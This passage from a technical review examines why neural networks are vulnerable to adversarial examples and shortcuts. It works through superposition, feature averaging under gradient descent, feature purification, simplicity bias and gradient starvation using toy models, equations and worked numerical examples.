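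The disagreement depends on whether every layer must carry all the features. A deep network can compute some features early, use them and discard them, so its layers need not be more crowded. Depth also changes how a network transforms its input in ways unrelated to crowding. The finding counts against the simple rule that networks with narrower layers are more vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about superposition itself.

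### Robust networks with more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training might be expected to reduce the number of features in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure that does not require known features. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, compute the share $p_i$ of the total activation that each autoencoder feature supplies, and turn the shares into an effective number of features:

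$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

Four features that each supply a quarter of the activation give $F=4$. If one supplies 97% and the other three supply 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions. In toy networks, the measure correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the weights.

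Adversarial training increased the number of effective features in some cases and reduced it in others. In small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, the number as much as doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the later ones gained up to four times as many. The gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues distinguish a regime of abundance, in which a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, from one of scarcity, in which it has to give features up.

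They take these results to contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that adversarial training always lowers the number of features, but a network can add features without increasing their overlap. A layer with 500 neurons and 100 effective features has room for many more at right angles, which would add no interference. Testing the mechanism itself would require measuring how much the features overlap, and $F$ measures only how evenly activation is spread among them.

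The number of classes in each dataset also helps reconcile these results with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet is more likely to be in the regime of scarcity. However, both measures depend on how well an autoencoder recovers a network's features, and Bereska and colleagues advise using theirs only to compare networks measured in the same way.

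### Why adversarial training reduces superposition

Where adversarial training does lower superposition, the network might be removing interference, or it might be dropping non-robust features, which an attacker can easily change. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues mainly for the second explanation, in which superposition falls because the network has fewer features to store.

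Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis and counted a feature as dropped when the length of its direction fell below 0.01. In one experiment, the data contained 30 features multiplied by 6.0 to represent robust features and 70 multiplied by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested, while an ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

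The match is perfect largely because of how Elimadi built the data. The attack could be up to a tenth as long as the average input. At the highest sparsity, that is a length of about 0.9, while an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19. One attack could therefore erase or invent about twenty non-robust features at once, but could change a single robust feature by only about a sixth of its value. Ignoring the non-robust features also adds almost nothing to the network's reconstruction error. These features differ from the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which are useful because they predict a label. The toy network has no labels, and Elimadi describes the construction as an approximation.

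Elimadi also chose the four levels of sparsity because adversarially trained networks consistently dropped more features than ordinary networks at those levels. Both kinds of network drop most features when the data is much denser and keep them all when it is much sparser.

Another of Elimadi's experiments fits the explanation less well. When all 100 features had the same amplitude, adversarial training still made the network drop more of them than ordinary training did. No feature was weaker than the rest, so the network cannot have dropped features for being weak. Interference is a more plausible reason, because an attacker can exploit every pair of overlapping features, and dropping some features leaves more room for the others. Elimadi reports that the dropped features had the more harmful overlaps. Both explanations may therefore hold, and how much each contributes may depend on how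 much the features in the data differ in strength.

If the loss of weak features explains much of the fall in superposition after adversarial training in real networks, that fall is poor evidence that superposition made the networks vulnerable. It could be a side effect of removing features that were already fragile in the data.

### Sufficiency, necessity and prevalence

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability in networks that have to compress their features, and the toy experiments support this claim. In the strongest control, attacks failed once the layer had a dimension for every class, but Shi and colleagues note that widening the layer adds capacity as well as removing the overlap. This matters little for the linear toy network, because the formula shows exactly how evidence for unrelated classes changes the label. Deep networks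 have no such formula for the features in their middle layers, and the extra capacity could help them resist attacks in other ways.

It is still unclear what share of the adversarial examples found in ordinary networks depends on overlapping features. Shi and colleagues consider the question unresolved, partly because the two autoencoder measures respond differently to adversarial training. There is reason to expect superposition to be common. Larger language models need larger autoencoders to describe their activations, which suggests that the number of features grows with the space available, and Stevinson and colleagues found superposition even in networks without a narrow layer. But attacks do not necessarily rely on superposition even if it is common, as the nearly constant accuracy of the vision transformers under attack illustrates.

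A more decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features in a trained network without changing its width or its accuracy on clean inputs, and then attack the network. Some overlap would have to remain, but the experimenter could rearrange the features so that an attacker can combine fewer of them against any one target. The unexpectedly robust toy networks of Gorton and Lewis suggest this is possible. None of the experiments on superposition has measured reliance on shortcuts, so they do not support the premise that adversarial examples and shortcut learning share a cause.

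## Proofs that gradient descent merges features it could keep apart

In the experiments on superposition, features overlap because the layer is too narrow to hold them all at right angles. Several theorems show that even in networks with enough room, gradient descent arrives at a fragile network whose neurons blend separate features, although a robust network exists for the same task.

### Two ways to classify the same clusters

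Suppose the data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with half the clusters in class $+1$ and half in class $-1$. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ each have length $\sqrt d$ and are at right angles to one another. Each input is a centre plus random noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. In this example, $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, so each centre has length 100.

One classifier adds up the centres, using the class $y_j$ of each cluster as its sign:

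$$s(x)=u\cdot x,\qquad u=\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\,\mu_j .$$

At a positive centre $\mu_1$ the score is $\mu_1\cdot\mu_1=d$, because the other products are zero. The vector $u$ has length $\sqrt{kd}$, so the distance from $\mu_1$ to the boundary, where the score is zero, is

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{d/k}=10 .$$

Another classifier finds the nearest centre and returns its class. Its boundary lies halfway between $\mu_1$ and a centre of the other class. Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the boundary is $\sqrt{2d}/2=\sqrt{d/2}\approx 71$ from $\mu_1$.

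Both classifiers are right on nearly all ordinary inputs. The noise has a total length of about 100, but it moves a point only about 1 unit along $u$, so it almost never reaches the first boundary, 10 units away. An attacker can put the whole perturbation along $u$ by subtracting 1% of every positive centre and adding 1% of every negative one. The input's product with $\mu_1$ then falls from 10,000 to 9,900, while its product with each negative centre rises to 100, so $\mu_1$ is still by far the nearest centre. But in the sum, the other 49 positive centres now contribute −4,900 and the 50 negative ones −5,000, which exactly cancels the 9,900.

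### Why gradient descent adds the centres together

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can classify data of this kind robustly. The network has one neuron per cluster, with weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of −2, so each neuron outputs 2 at its own cluster's centre and 0 at the others. In the worked example, the network's output at a centre keeps its sign until the perturbation reaches length 50.

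They also proved that training does not find this network. Their theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow drives the direction of the weights $\theta$ towards a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{for every training example } i .$$

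Frei and colleagues showed that the network at every such point classifies new data well, but that a perturbation of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to make it misclassify. The result holds at any width, so adding neurons does not make the network robust.

A rough calculation suggests why gradient descent would merge features. A hidden neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $v$ adds $\tfrac12(\|w\|^2+v^2)$ to the quantity being minimised, which is at least $\|w\|\,|v|$. If each of the 50 positive centres has its own neuron, the smallest total that gives an output of 1 at every centre is $50/\sqrt d=0.5$, ignoring biases. A single neuron pointing along the sum of the 50 centres gives the same outputs with a total of only $\sqrt{k/(2d)}\approx 0.07$.

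The harmful perturbation is a multiple of $u$, and only its sign depends on the class. It works on nearly all inputs and on every network that gradient flow could reach, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. But Nakkiran's perturbations fooled one network and almost never fooled another trained on the same data, so real networks must also have weaknesses that the theorem doesn't describe.

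Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that after a finite number of gradient descent steps, every neuron that contributes to the positive class points almost exactly along the sum of the positive centres, with equal weight on each. The neurons that contribute to the negative class do the same with the negative centres. The network then has nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy against perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

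### Finer labels and a different activation

Li and colleagues then trained a similar network to predict the cluster instead of the class. They added the probabilities of the clusters in each class to get a class prediction. They proved that each neuron now aligns with a single cluster centre, and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ without adversarial training.

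Finer labels do not guarantee separate features. Li and colleagues constructed a network that names every cluster correctly but is as fragile as the averaging one, because each neuron adds its own centre to the sum of all the centres in its class. The finer labels help because gradient descent finds a network with separate features among those that fit the labels.

Their experiments on images agree with the theorem. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet18 on the ten labels and another on the two groups. On the two-group task, the network trained on ten labels was more robust to $\ell_2$ attacks. The same happened when the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Yet networks with ordinary ten-class training on CIFAR-10 have almost no robust accuracy, so separating the named classes can solve only part of the problem. Each class may contain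 unlabelled subclasses, such as different kinds of truck, that the network still merges. As support, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition more robust.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and changed the activation. Their polynomial ReLU gives a neuron with weights $w$ the output

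$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}} .$$

For inputs of length 1, this activation is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$. Early in training, when the weights are tiny, each centre in a neuron's class pulls the neuron towards itself with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. If a neuron has a cosine of 0.6 with one centre and 0.3 with another, the ratio of cosines starts at 2:1. With $p=1$, the ordinary ReLU, both centres pull equally, so the ratio shrinks and the neuron settles between them. With $p=3$, the first centre pulls four times as hard, so the ratio grows until the neuron aligns with that centre. With $p=2$, the first centre pulls twice as hard and the ratio stays the same, which is why the change requires $p>2$.

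Min and Vidal conjectured that training with a large enough $p$ leads to the separate solution, and later proved this for $p>2$ in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the network with $p=3$ came close to the best possible robustness, while an ordinary two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and logistic regression all failed to become robust.

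The evidence from real images is harder to interpret. When networks classified digits as odd or even, a higher $p$ made them more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images, but their neurons did not learn individual digits. Robustness also improved on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels already separate the digits, so the activation function must help in some way that the theorem does not describe. Min and Vidal suspect that it keeps the hidden activations spread over more dimensions.

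### Feature purification

The blending can also be slight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, studied inputs built from $d$ features with perpendicular directions $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of length 1. Each input contains about $s$ of them, with coefficients $z_j$, plus noise. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^*_j z_j$, where all the $w^*_j$ are of similar size. They proved that after ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly the form

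$$w\;\approx\; w^*_j M_j\;+\;\frac{s}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^*_{j'}M_{j'} ,$$

up to constant and slowly growing factors. The first term is a clean feature, and the second is a small amount of every other feature, which they call a dense mixture.

Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and $s=25$, every $w^*_j$ is 1 or −1, and each active feature has a coefficient of 0.2 or −0.2. The mixture contains each feature with a weight of 0.0025. On an ordinary input, it changes a neuron's response by about 0.0025, negligible next to the 0.2 from the neuron's own feature. An attacker can spread a perturbation of length 0.2 evenly over all 10,000 features, each in the direction that opposes the label. The mixture then shifts every neuron by 0.05. The activation function blocks this shift in the inactive neurons, but the 25 active ones pass on a total of 1.25, enough to reverse a score that is typically about 1. With clean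 features, the same perturbation would change the score by only 0.05.

The mixture builds up because gradient descent keeps adding whatever correlates with the label at the current step. The direction $\sum_j w^*_jM_j$ always correlates with the label because it defines the label. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the mixture accumulates even if training starts from clean features, and their theorem holds with unlimited data, so overfitting is not the cause. They also proved that adversarial training makes the network robust by removing the mixture and leaving the clean features in place, which changes only a vanishing fraction of the weights' squared length.

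In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%, while the neurons' weights stayed similar to those from ordinary training. Clean accuracy was above 80% before adversarial training and above 65% after it. Some similarity is expected because adversarial training started from the ordinary weights. Without a list of the features in photographs, it is also hard to check whether adversarial training removed a mixture of other features from the weights.

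Purification seems to conflict with Elimadi's finding that adversarially trained toy networks drop some features altogether. The difference may come from the data. In the purification model, every feature matters about equally for the label, and the permitted attacks are too small to erase an active one, so dropping features would reduce accuracy for little gain. Some of Elimadi's features are too weak to survive an attack, so the network lowers its loss under attack by dropping them.

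### The kind of mixing involved

The averaging theorems establish mixed factors that no rotation can separate. In effect, the hidden layer of an averaging network holds two numbers, the input's product with the sum of the positive centres and its product with the sum of the negative ones. All 50 positive centres produce the same pair, (10,000, 0), so no decoder can tell which cluster an input came from. This rules out superposition as Shi and colleagues use the term, which requires that a decoder can recover the features. The dense mixture in the purification model is a milder case, since each neuron still responds mainly to one feature.

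Because the averaging network loses this information, its fragility can be traced directly to the merging. One perturbation of length 10 takes a positive centre to the pair (5,000, 5,000), and another of the same length takes a negative centre to the same pair. The hidden layer is then identical for both inputs, so no readout can classify both correctly. A network of the same width, trained on the same data and with nearly the same clean accuracy, avoids this by keeping the centres apart. This comparison is the strongest support for the third premise of the entanglement reading, that mixing causes the failures, because the experiments on superposition mostly had to change the width of a layer or the data to change the overlap.

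But separate neurons alone do not make a network robust. Suppose each centre has its own ReLU neuron with no bias, and the readout adds the outputs with the sign of each class. An attacker can slightly raise all 50 neurons for the negative class at once, so the boundary is only a distance of about 14 from a centre. The robust networks in these theorems also suppress weak responses, using a negative bias, a higher power or the softmax that turns scores into probabilities. The dense attack therefore works only if the network merges features or its readout adds up many weak responses.

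The averaging network adds up the evidence for all the clusters it merges, when it should check whether the input fits any one of them. Merging may be reasonable in itself, because the network merges only clusters with the same label, and people might not separate those either. For example, a representation of "vehicle" that ignores the difference between cars and trucks might be a useful abstraction.

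### Fragility without merging

A network can also be fragile because it learned the wrong features, even if it didn't merge them. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models an image as a set of patches and gives each class two features at right angles. The robust feature appears strongly in a few patches, and the non-robust one appears weakly in many. Early in training, a feature's influence grows with the cube of its strength, summed over patches. One patch of strength 10 therefore contributes 1,000, but 10,000 patches of strength 1 contribute 10,000. The network mainly learns the non-robust feature, which an attacker can replace with another class's non-robust feature. Adversarial training suppresses the non-robust feature and strengthens the robust one, but it doesn't have to separate them, because they are already separate, as in the model of Tsipras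 and colleagues.

Slow training can leave a boundary in a bad place even when there are no features to merge. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two hidden neurons and two training points on a line, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but from almost every starting point the distance shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the remaining distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

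### How well the assumptions fit real images

| Theorem | Data | Network and training |
|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Nearly orthogonal clusters, limited in number | Two-layer ReLU, gradient flow, any width |
| Li and colleagues | Exactly orthogonal clusters, $d$ at least of order $k^{10}$ | Two-layer ReLU, small initial weights, fixed output weights |
| Min and Vidal, 2025 | Exactly orthogonal, tight clusters | Two-layer polynomial ReLU with $p>2$, gradient flow, small and specially placed initial weights |
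| Allen-Zhu and Li | Sparse sums of orthogonal features | Two-layer ReLU, fixed output weights, biases raised on a set schedule |

These proofs assume two-layer networks, small initial weights and data in round clusters at right angles to each other. Photographs do not form such clusters, and image classifiers have many more layers and usually start with larger weights. The size of the initial weights matters because Min and Vidal found that the polynomial ReLU produces a robust network only when they are small. Their theorem also excludes ordinary random initialisation, although in their experiments training from random weights still reached the robust solution.

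Some of the numerical conditions are probably stricter than necessary. The worked example would meet Frei and colleagues' condition on the clusters only if the noise in each coordinate were below about 0.0024 instead of 1. Li and colleagues require on the order of ten billion dimensions for ten clusters, yet they observed averaging in a simulation with that many clusters and 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

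Merging might be even more common when the directions are not at right angles. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek, 2025) studies a related problem in which a network has to learn $k$ directions that all overlap by the same amount. When the overlap is small, the solution that averages the directions is a saddle point, which training can leave. Above a threshold of $c/(c+k)$, for some constant $c$, that solution becomes a minimum, where training can get stuck. If $c$ is 1, the threshold for 100 directions is an overlap of about 1%.

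Cluster structure may describe a trained network's later layers better than it describes raw pixels. Min and Vidal found such clusters in the last-layer features of a pretrained ResNet152. When they grouped 256 object classes into ten arbitrary superclasses and trained a small network on those features, robustness again rose with $p$. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives robustness guarantees from such clusters, which are only approximate in real models. But a layer that already separates the classes was itself trained on detailed labels, so we can't tell from these results whether the earlier layers merged features.

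## Simplicity bias and whether the intended feature is missing, mixed in or ignored

The theorems on merged clusters describe networks that add together several features of the same class. A network can also fail because of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest predictive feature and neglect more complex ones. If grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow, this bias could lead a network to identify cows by grass, whether or not its representation mixes the two features. Whether a shortcut is evidence of entanglement therefore depends on what happens to the neglected feature inside the network.

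### One simple feature among fifty

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of that feature alone. In the main dataset they built, each input has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. The first lies between 0.1 and 1 for the positive class and between −1 and −0.1 for the negative class, so a single threshold at zero separates them. Along each of the other 49 coordinates, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds.

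To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced some coordinates' values with values drawn at random from other examples. This keeps each coordinate's distribution the same but breaks its connection with the label. They measured how well the network's scores still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the measure to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the scores. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network with one simple coordinate and 249 complex ones. The networks reached 100% accuracy when the experimenters removed the simple coordinate, so they were able to learn the complex features.

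Networks can rely on the simple feature even when it is the worse predictor. In another dataset, the simple coordinate was noisy and could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex coordinate could still give 100%. The networks reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to chance when the noisy coordinate was shuffled. The bias therefore lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data, where shortcuts usually do well.

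Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They placed handwritten 0s above photographs of cars and handwritten 1s above photographs of trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. They also analyzed a simplified dataset with one simple coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many noise coordinates. They proved that a network with one hidden layer learns the simple coordinate, while its weights on the three-band coordinate barely change from their random starting values.

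It is easy to say what the features are in these datasets, but not in photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute the field's reliance on partly artificial data to the lack of a general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues call it a conjecture that their findings apply more widely.

### Small margins without mixing

Shah and colleagues also argue that simplicity bias makes networks vulnerable to attack. If a classifier averages separate predictions from each of $d$ coordinates, an attacker has to change a fixed share of the coordinates to reverse the average, which takes a perturbation whose $\ell_2$ length grows like $\sqrt d$. An attacker can mislead a network that uses only one coordinate by changing that coordinate, with a perturbation whose length does not grow with $d$.

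The attacks they found fit this account. They searched for universal perturbations, single changes that mislead a network on many inputs. On the main dataset, 99.6% of the perturbation was in the simple coordinate, and on the combined pictures 99.3% was in the digit. Networks with different architectures had nearly the same universal perturbation, presumably because the same feature was simplest for all of them. This would be another reason attacks transfer between networks.

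In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier was fragile because it used many features. Using more features improves robustness only if each one is hard for an attacker to change. In that model, the weak features differ between the classes by less than the attacker can shift each one, and the attacker can shift all of them at once. In the dataset of Shah and colleagues, the bands are wide and the total length of the attacker's perturbation is limited.

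On this argument, adversarial examples and shortcuts have a common cause, as the fourth premise of the entanglement reading requires, but the cause is simplicity bias rather than entanglement. Even if the network represented the simple feature separately from all others, it would still be fragile because it uses no other feature. However, the argument applies only to simple features that a small perturbation can reverse, and an invisible change cannot remove the grass from a photograph. Simplicity bias could explain both failures in photographs if some simple cues are visible, like grass, and others are faint pixel patterns.

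### How one feature holds back another

Part of the explanation for simplicity bias lies in the loss function. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is

$$\ell(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

The margin $m$ is the network's score multiplied by the correct label ($+1$ or $-1$), so it is positive when the network is right and large when it is both right and confident. The slope of the logistic loss has size $1/(1+e^{m})$, which scales how much an example changes the weights. At $m=0$ the slope's size is 0.5, and at $m=5$ it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Once a network can confidently and correctly classify a picture of a cow from the grass, that picture contributes almost nothing to learning the cow's shape.

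*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strengths. They studied very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

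$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

meaning that the network would have learned $j$ better if $i$ had been weaker. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength when training examples contain some of both.

The features are perpendicular directions by construction, so they don't overlap. One feature still interferes with learning another because the two occur in the same examples. This interference happens during training, and the trained network can still represent the features without mixing them.

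Pezeshki and colleagues showed this effect by training a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, other optimisers and standard regularisation did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did. The penalty keeps margins from growing, so examples continue to affect the weights after the network has learned the easy feature.

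### A shortcut that adds no information

One might expect a network to use a shortcut because it improves predictions on the training data. But in many tasks the core feature already determines the label, and the shortcut adds nothing. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that training can favour the shortcut even then. Their inputs have the form

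$$x=(B\,z,\;y,\;\delta),$$

where $y$ is the label and serves as a perfect core feature, $z$ is a shortcut that usually equals $y$, $B>1$ makes the shortcut larger, and $\delta$ is a list of random noise values.

When a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves its weights towards the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The core feature alone achieves this with a weight of 1, but the shortcut and noise together can achieve it with a much shorter weight vector. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the shortcut is wrong for 10 of them, $B=10$, and there are 3,000 noise coordinates.

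Suppose a classifier gives the shortcut a weight of 0.16 and the core feature a weight of zero. The shortcut then adds 1.6 to the margins of 990 examples and subtracts 1.6 from the other ten. The classifier can correct those ten by memorising their noise, which means adding $0.001\,y\,\delta$ to the noise weights for each one. This raises each of the ten margins by about 3, because each noise vector has a large product with itself, but it typically shifts the other margins by only about 0.17. All the training margins are then above 1, and the weight vector has a length of about 0.24. On new examples where the shortcut is wrong, the memorised noise does not help, and the classifier is almost always wrong.

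Puli and colleagues proved that the classifier with the smallest weight norm depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut is large enough, its exceptions are rare enough and there are enough noise coordinates. The effect can also occur when a model has fewer weights than training examples. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates, where the shortcut was right 90% of the time, reached 100% training accuracy. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

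They also proved that if there are more examples than coordinates and all margins must be equal, the classifier has to use the core feature alone. Loss functions that penalise margins above a target reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks. The result matters for the entanglement reading because the classifier learns a mixed decision even though the shortcut, the core feature and the noise each have their own coordinate in its input.

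### A proof for a nonlinear feature

A linear model cannot show how a network builds, or fails to build, a complicated feature in its hidden layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained at once. Every input is a list of $d$ values, each either 1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, $-x_1x_2$, which is 1 when they differ and −1 when they match. Neither value alone gives any information about the label. The third value is a spurious feature that equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

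They proved that if exceptions are rare enough, meaning that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the input length $d$ grows, the network ends up following the spurious feature almost completely. Its accuracy approaches 100% where that feature is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even with enough training examples for the network to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

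In the proof, the spurious feature correlates with the label by itself, so the weights on it soon grow exponentially. The initial gradient toward the XOR feature is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Before the XOR feature can catch up, the spurious feature gives most examples large margins, so they contribute little to the gradient. The growth of the XOR feature is then exponentially suppressed, which is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features.

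With more exceptions, the network can recover. In simulations with 100 values per input and ten hidden neurons, several neurons picked up the XOR feature later in training. A simplified calculation for one neuron gives the rate at which that feature grows as

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the recovery is more than four times slower with 1%.

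The neurons in these simulations divided into two groups, one responding mainly to XOR, the core feature, and the other mainly to the spurious feature. The network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one, but in separate neurons. This is direct evidence that learning a shortcut does not necessarily produce an entangled code, though it comes only from a very small network.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw a similar order of learning with coloured digits, where the network learned the colour early and the digit only later. Training on smaller batches of examples reduced its reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the pictures increased it. They assume in their theory that the network already has separate parts for the two features, so the theory cannot show whether ordinary networks separate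 them.

### How much data it takes to leave a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch to the core feature. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, which are the prediction rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. With $N$ examples, a rule $p$ costs

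$$L(p)+N\,D(p)$$

bits, up to a term that is the same for every rule. $L(p)$ is the length of the rule, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that result from using $p$ instead of the true probabilities. A shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The core rule becomes cheaper when the number of examples exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{L(p_{\text{core}})-L(p_{\text{shortcut}})}{D(p_{\text{shortcut}})-D(p_{\text{core}})}.$$

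If the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per example, the switch comes at 4,000 examples.

To estimate $L$ for a feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label. They added up the extra loss on new examples before the networks had fully learned the rule. A rule counts as simple if a network can learn it from a few examples.

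They tested the prediction on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and the colour was a spurious feature. Networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more, and they switched sooner if the colour was less reliable. In other versions, each picture also had a watermark from a large set of arbitrary patterns, which was a better predictor than the digit but took many examples to learn. In those versions, networks with too much data switched from the digit to the watermark. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

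The close agreement is impressive, but the theory doesn't explain why one feature is faster to learn than the other. It measures complexity by how fast networks learn each feature alone, then uses this to predict which one they will rely on when both are available. It also compares rules that each use a single feature, while the trained networks shifted gradually and used both features around the switching point. Finally, it predicts which feature determines the output, but not whether the other feature is missing from the hidden layers or encoded there without being used.

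### Absent, mixed or ignored

When a network relies on a spurious feature, the core feature can be *absent* (the hidden layer does not encode it), *mixed* (the layer encodes it in a way that overlaps with the spurious feature) or *ignored* (the layer encodes it separately, but the readout gives it too little weight). Retraining only the readout on balanced data, in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, can help distinguish these states.

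Let $c$ and $b$ again be 1 for a cow and for grass, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the last hidden layer holds

$$h=c\,v_c+b\,v_b+\text{noise},$$

where the directions $v_c$ and $v_b$ have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$. The best readout for balanced data points at right angles to $v_b$ within the plane of the two directions. It picks up nothing of the background and a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the core feature. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction, this readout is almost always right at 90 degrees. It is still right 99.4% of the time at 30 degrees, where the directions overlap heavily, and 81% of the time at 10 degrees.

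If both features lie along exactly the same direction, a linear readout can fail even though the layer contains the information. Suppose the layer holds only the number $c+2b$. This number is 3 or −1 for cows and 1 or −3 for other animals, so any single threshold misclassifies at least one of the four combinations, though a nonlinear readout could tell all four apart.

| State of the core feature | Linear readout fitted on balanced data | Nonlinear readout fitted on balanced data |
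|---|---|---|
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance |
| Mixed | Anywhere from failure to nearly full accuracy, depending on overlap and noise | Can succeed where the linear one fails |
| Ignored | Nearly full accuracy | Nearly full accuracy |

If the nonlinear readout also fails, that is fairly good evidence that the feature is missing. High accuracy rules out a missing feature, but the feature could still be either mixed in or ignored.

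### When the neglected feature disappears

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on data with known features and then fitted readouts to find which ones remained. In one experiment, each input was a list of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a linear classifier could extract, and the other half carried a difficult one based on XOR. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature agreed only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the difficult one.

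A readout could recover the difficult feature reliably only from networks that used it to make predictions. Nonlinear readouts did little better, which suggests the feature was absent from the other networks. The easy feature remained fairly readable even when it was useless. Readouts could also recover the value of a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, so some of the information needed to compute the difficult feature had reached the last hidden layer, but the network had not combined it into the feature.

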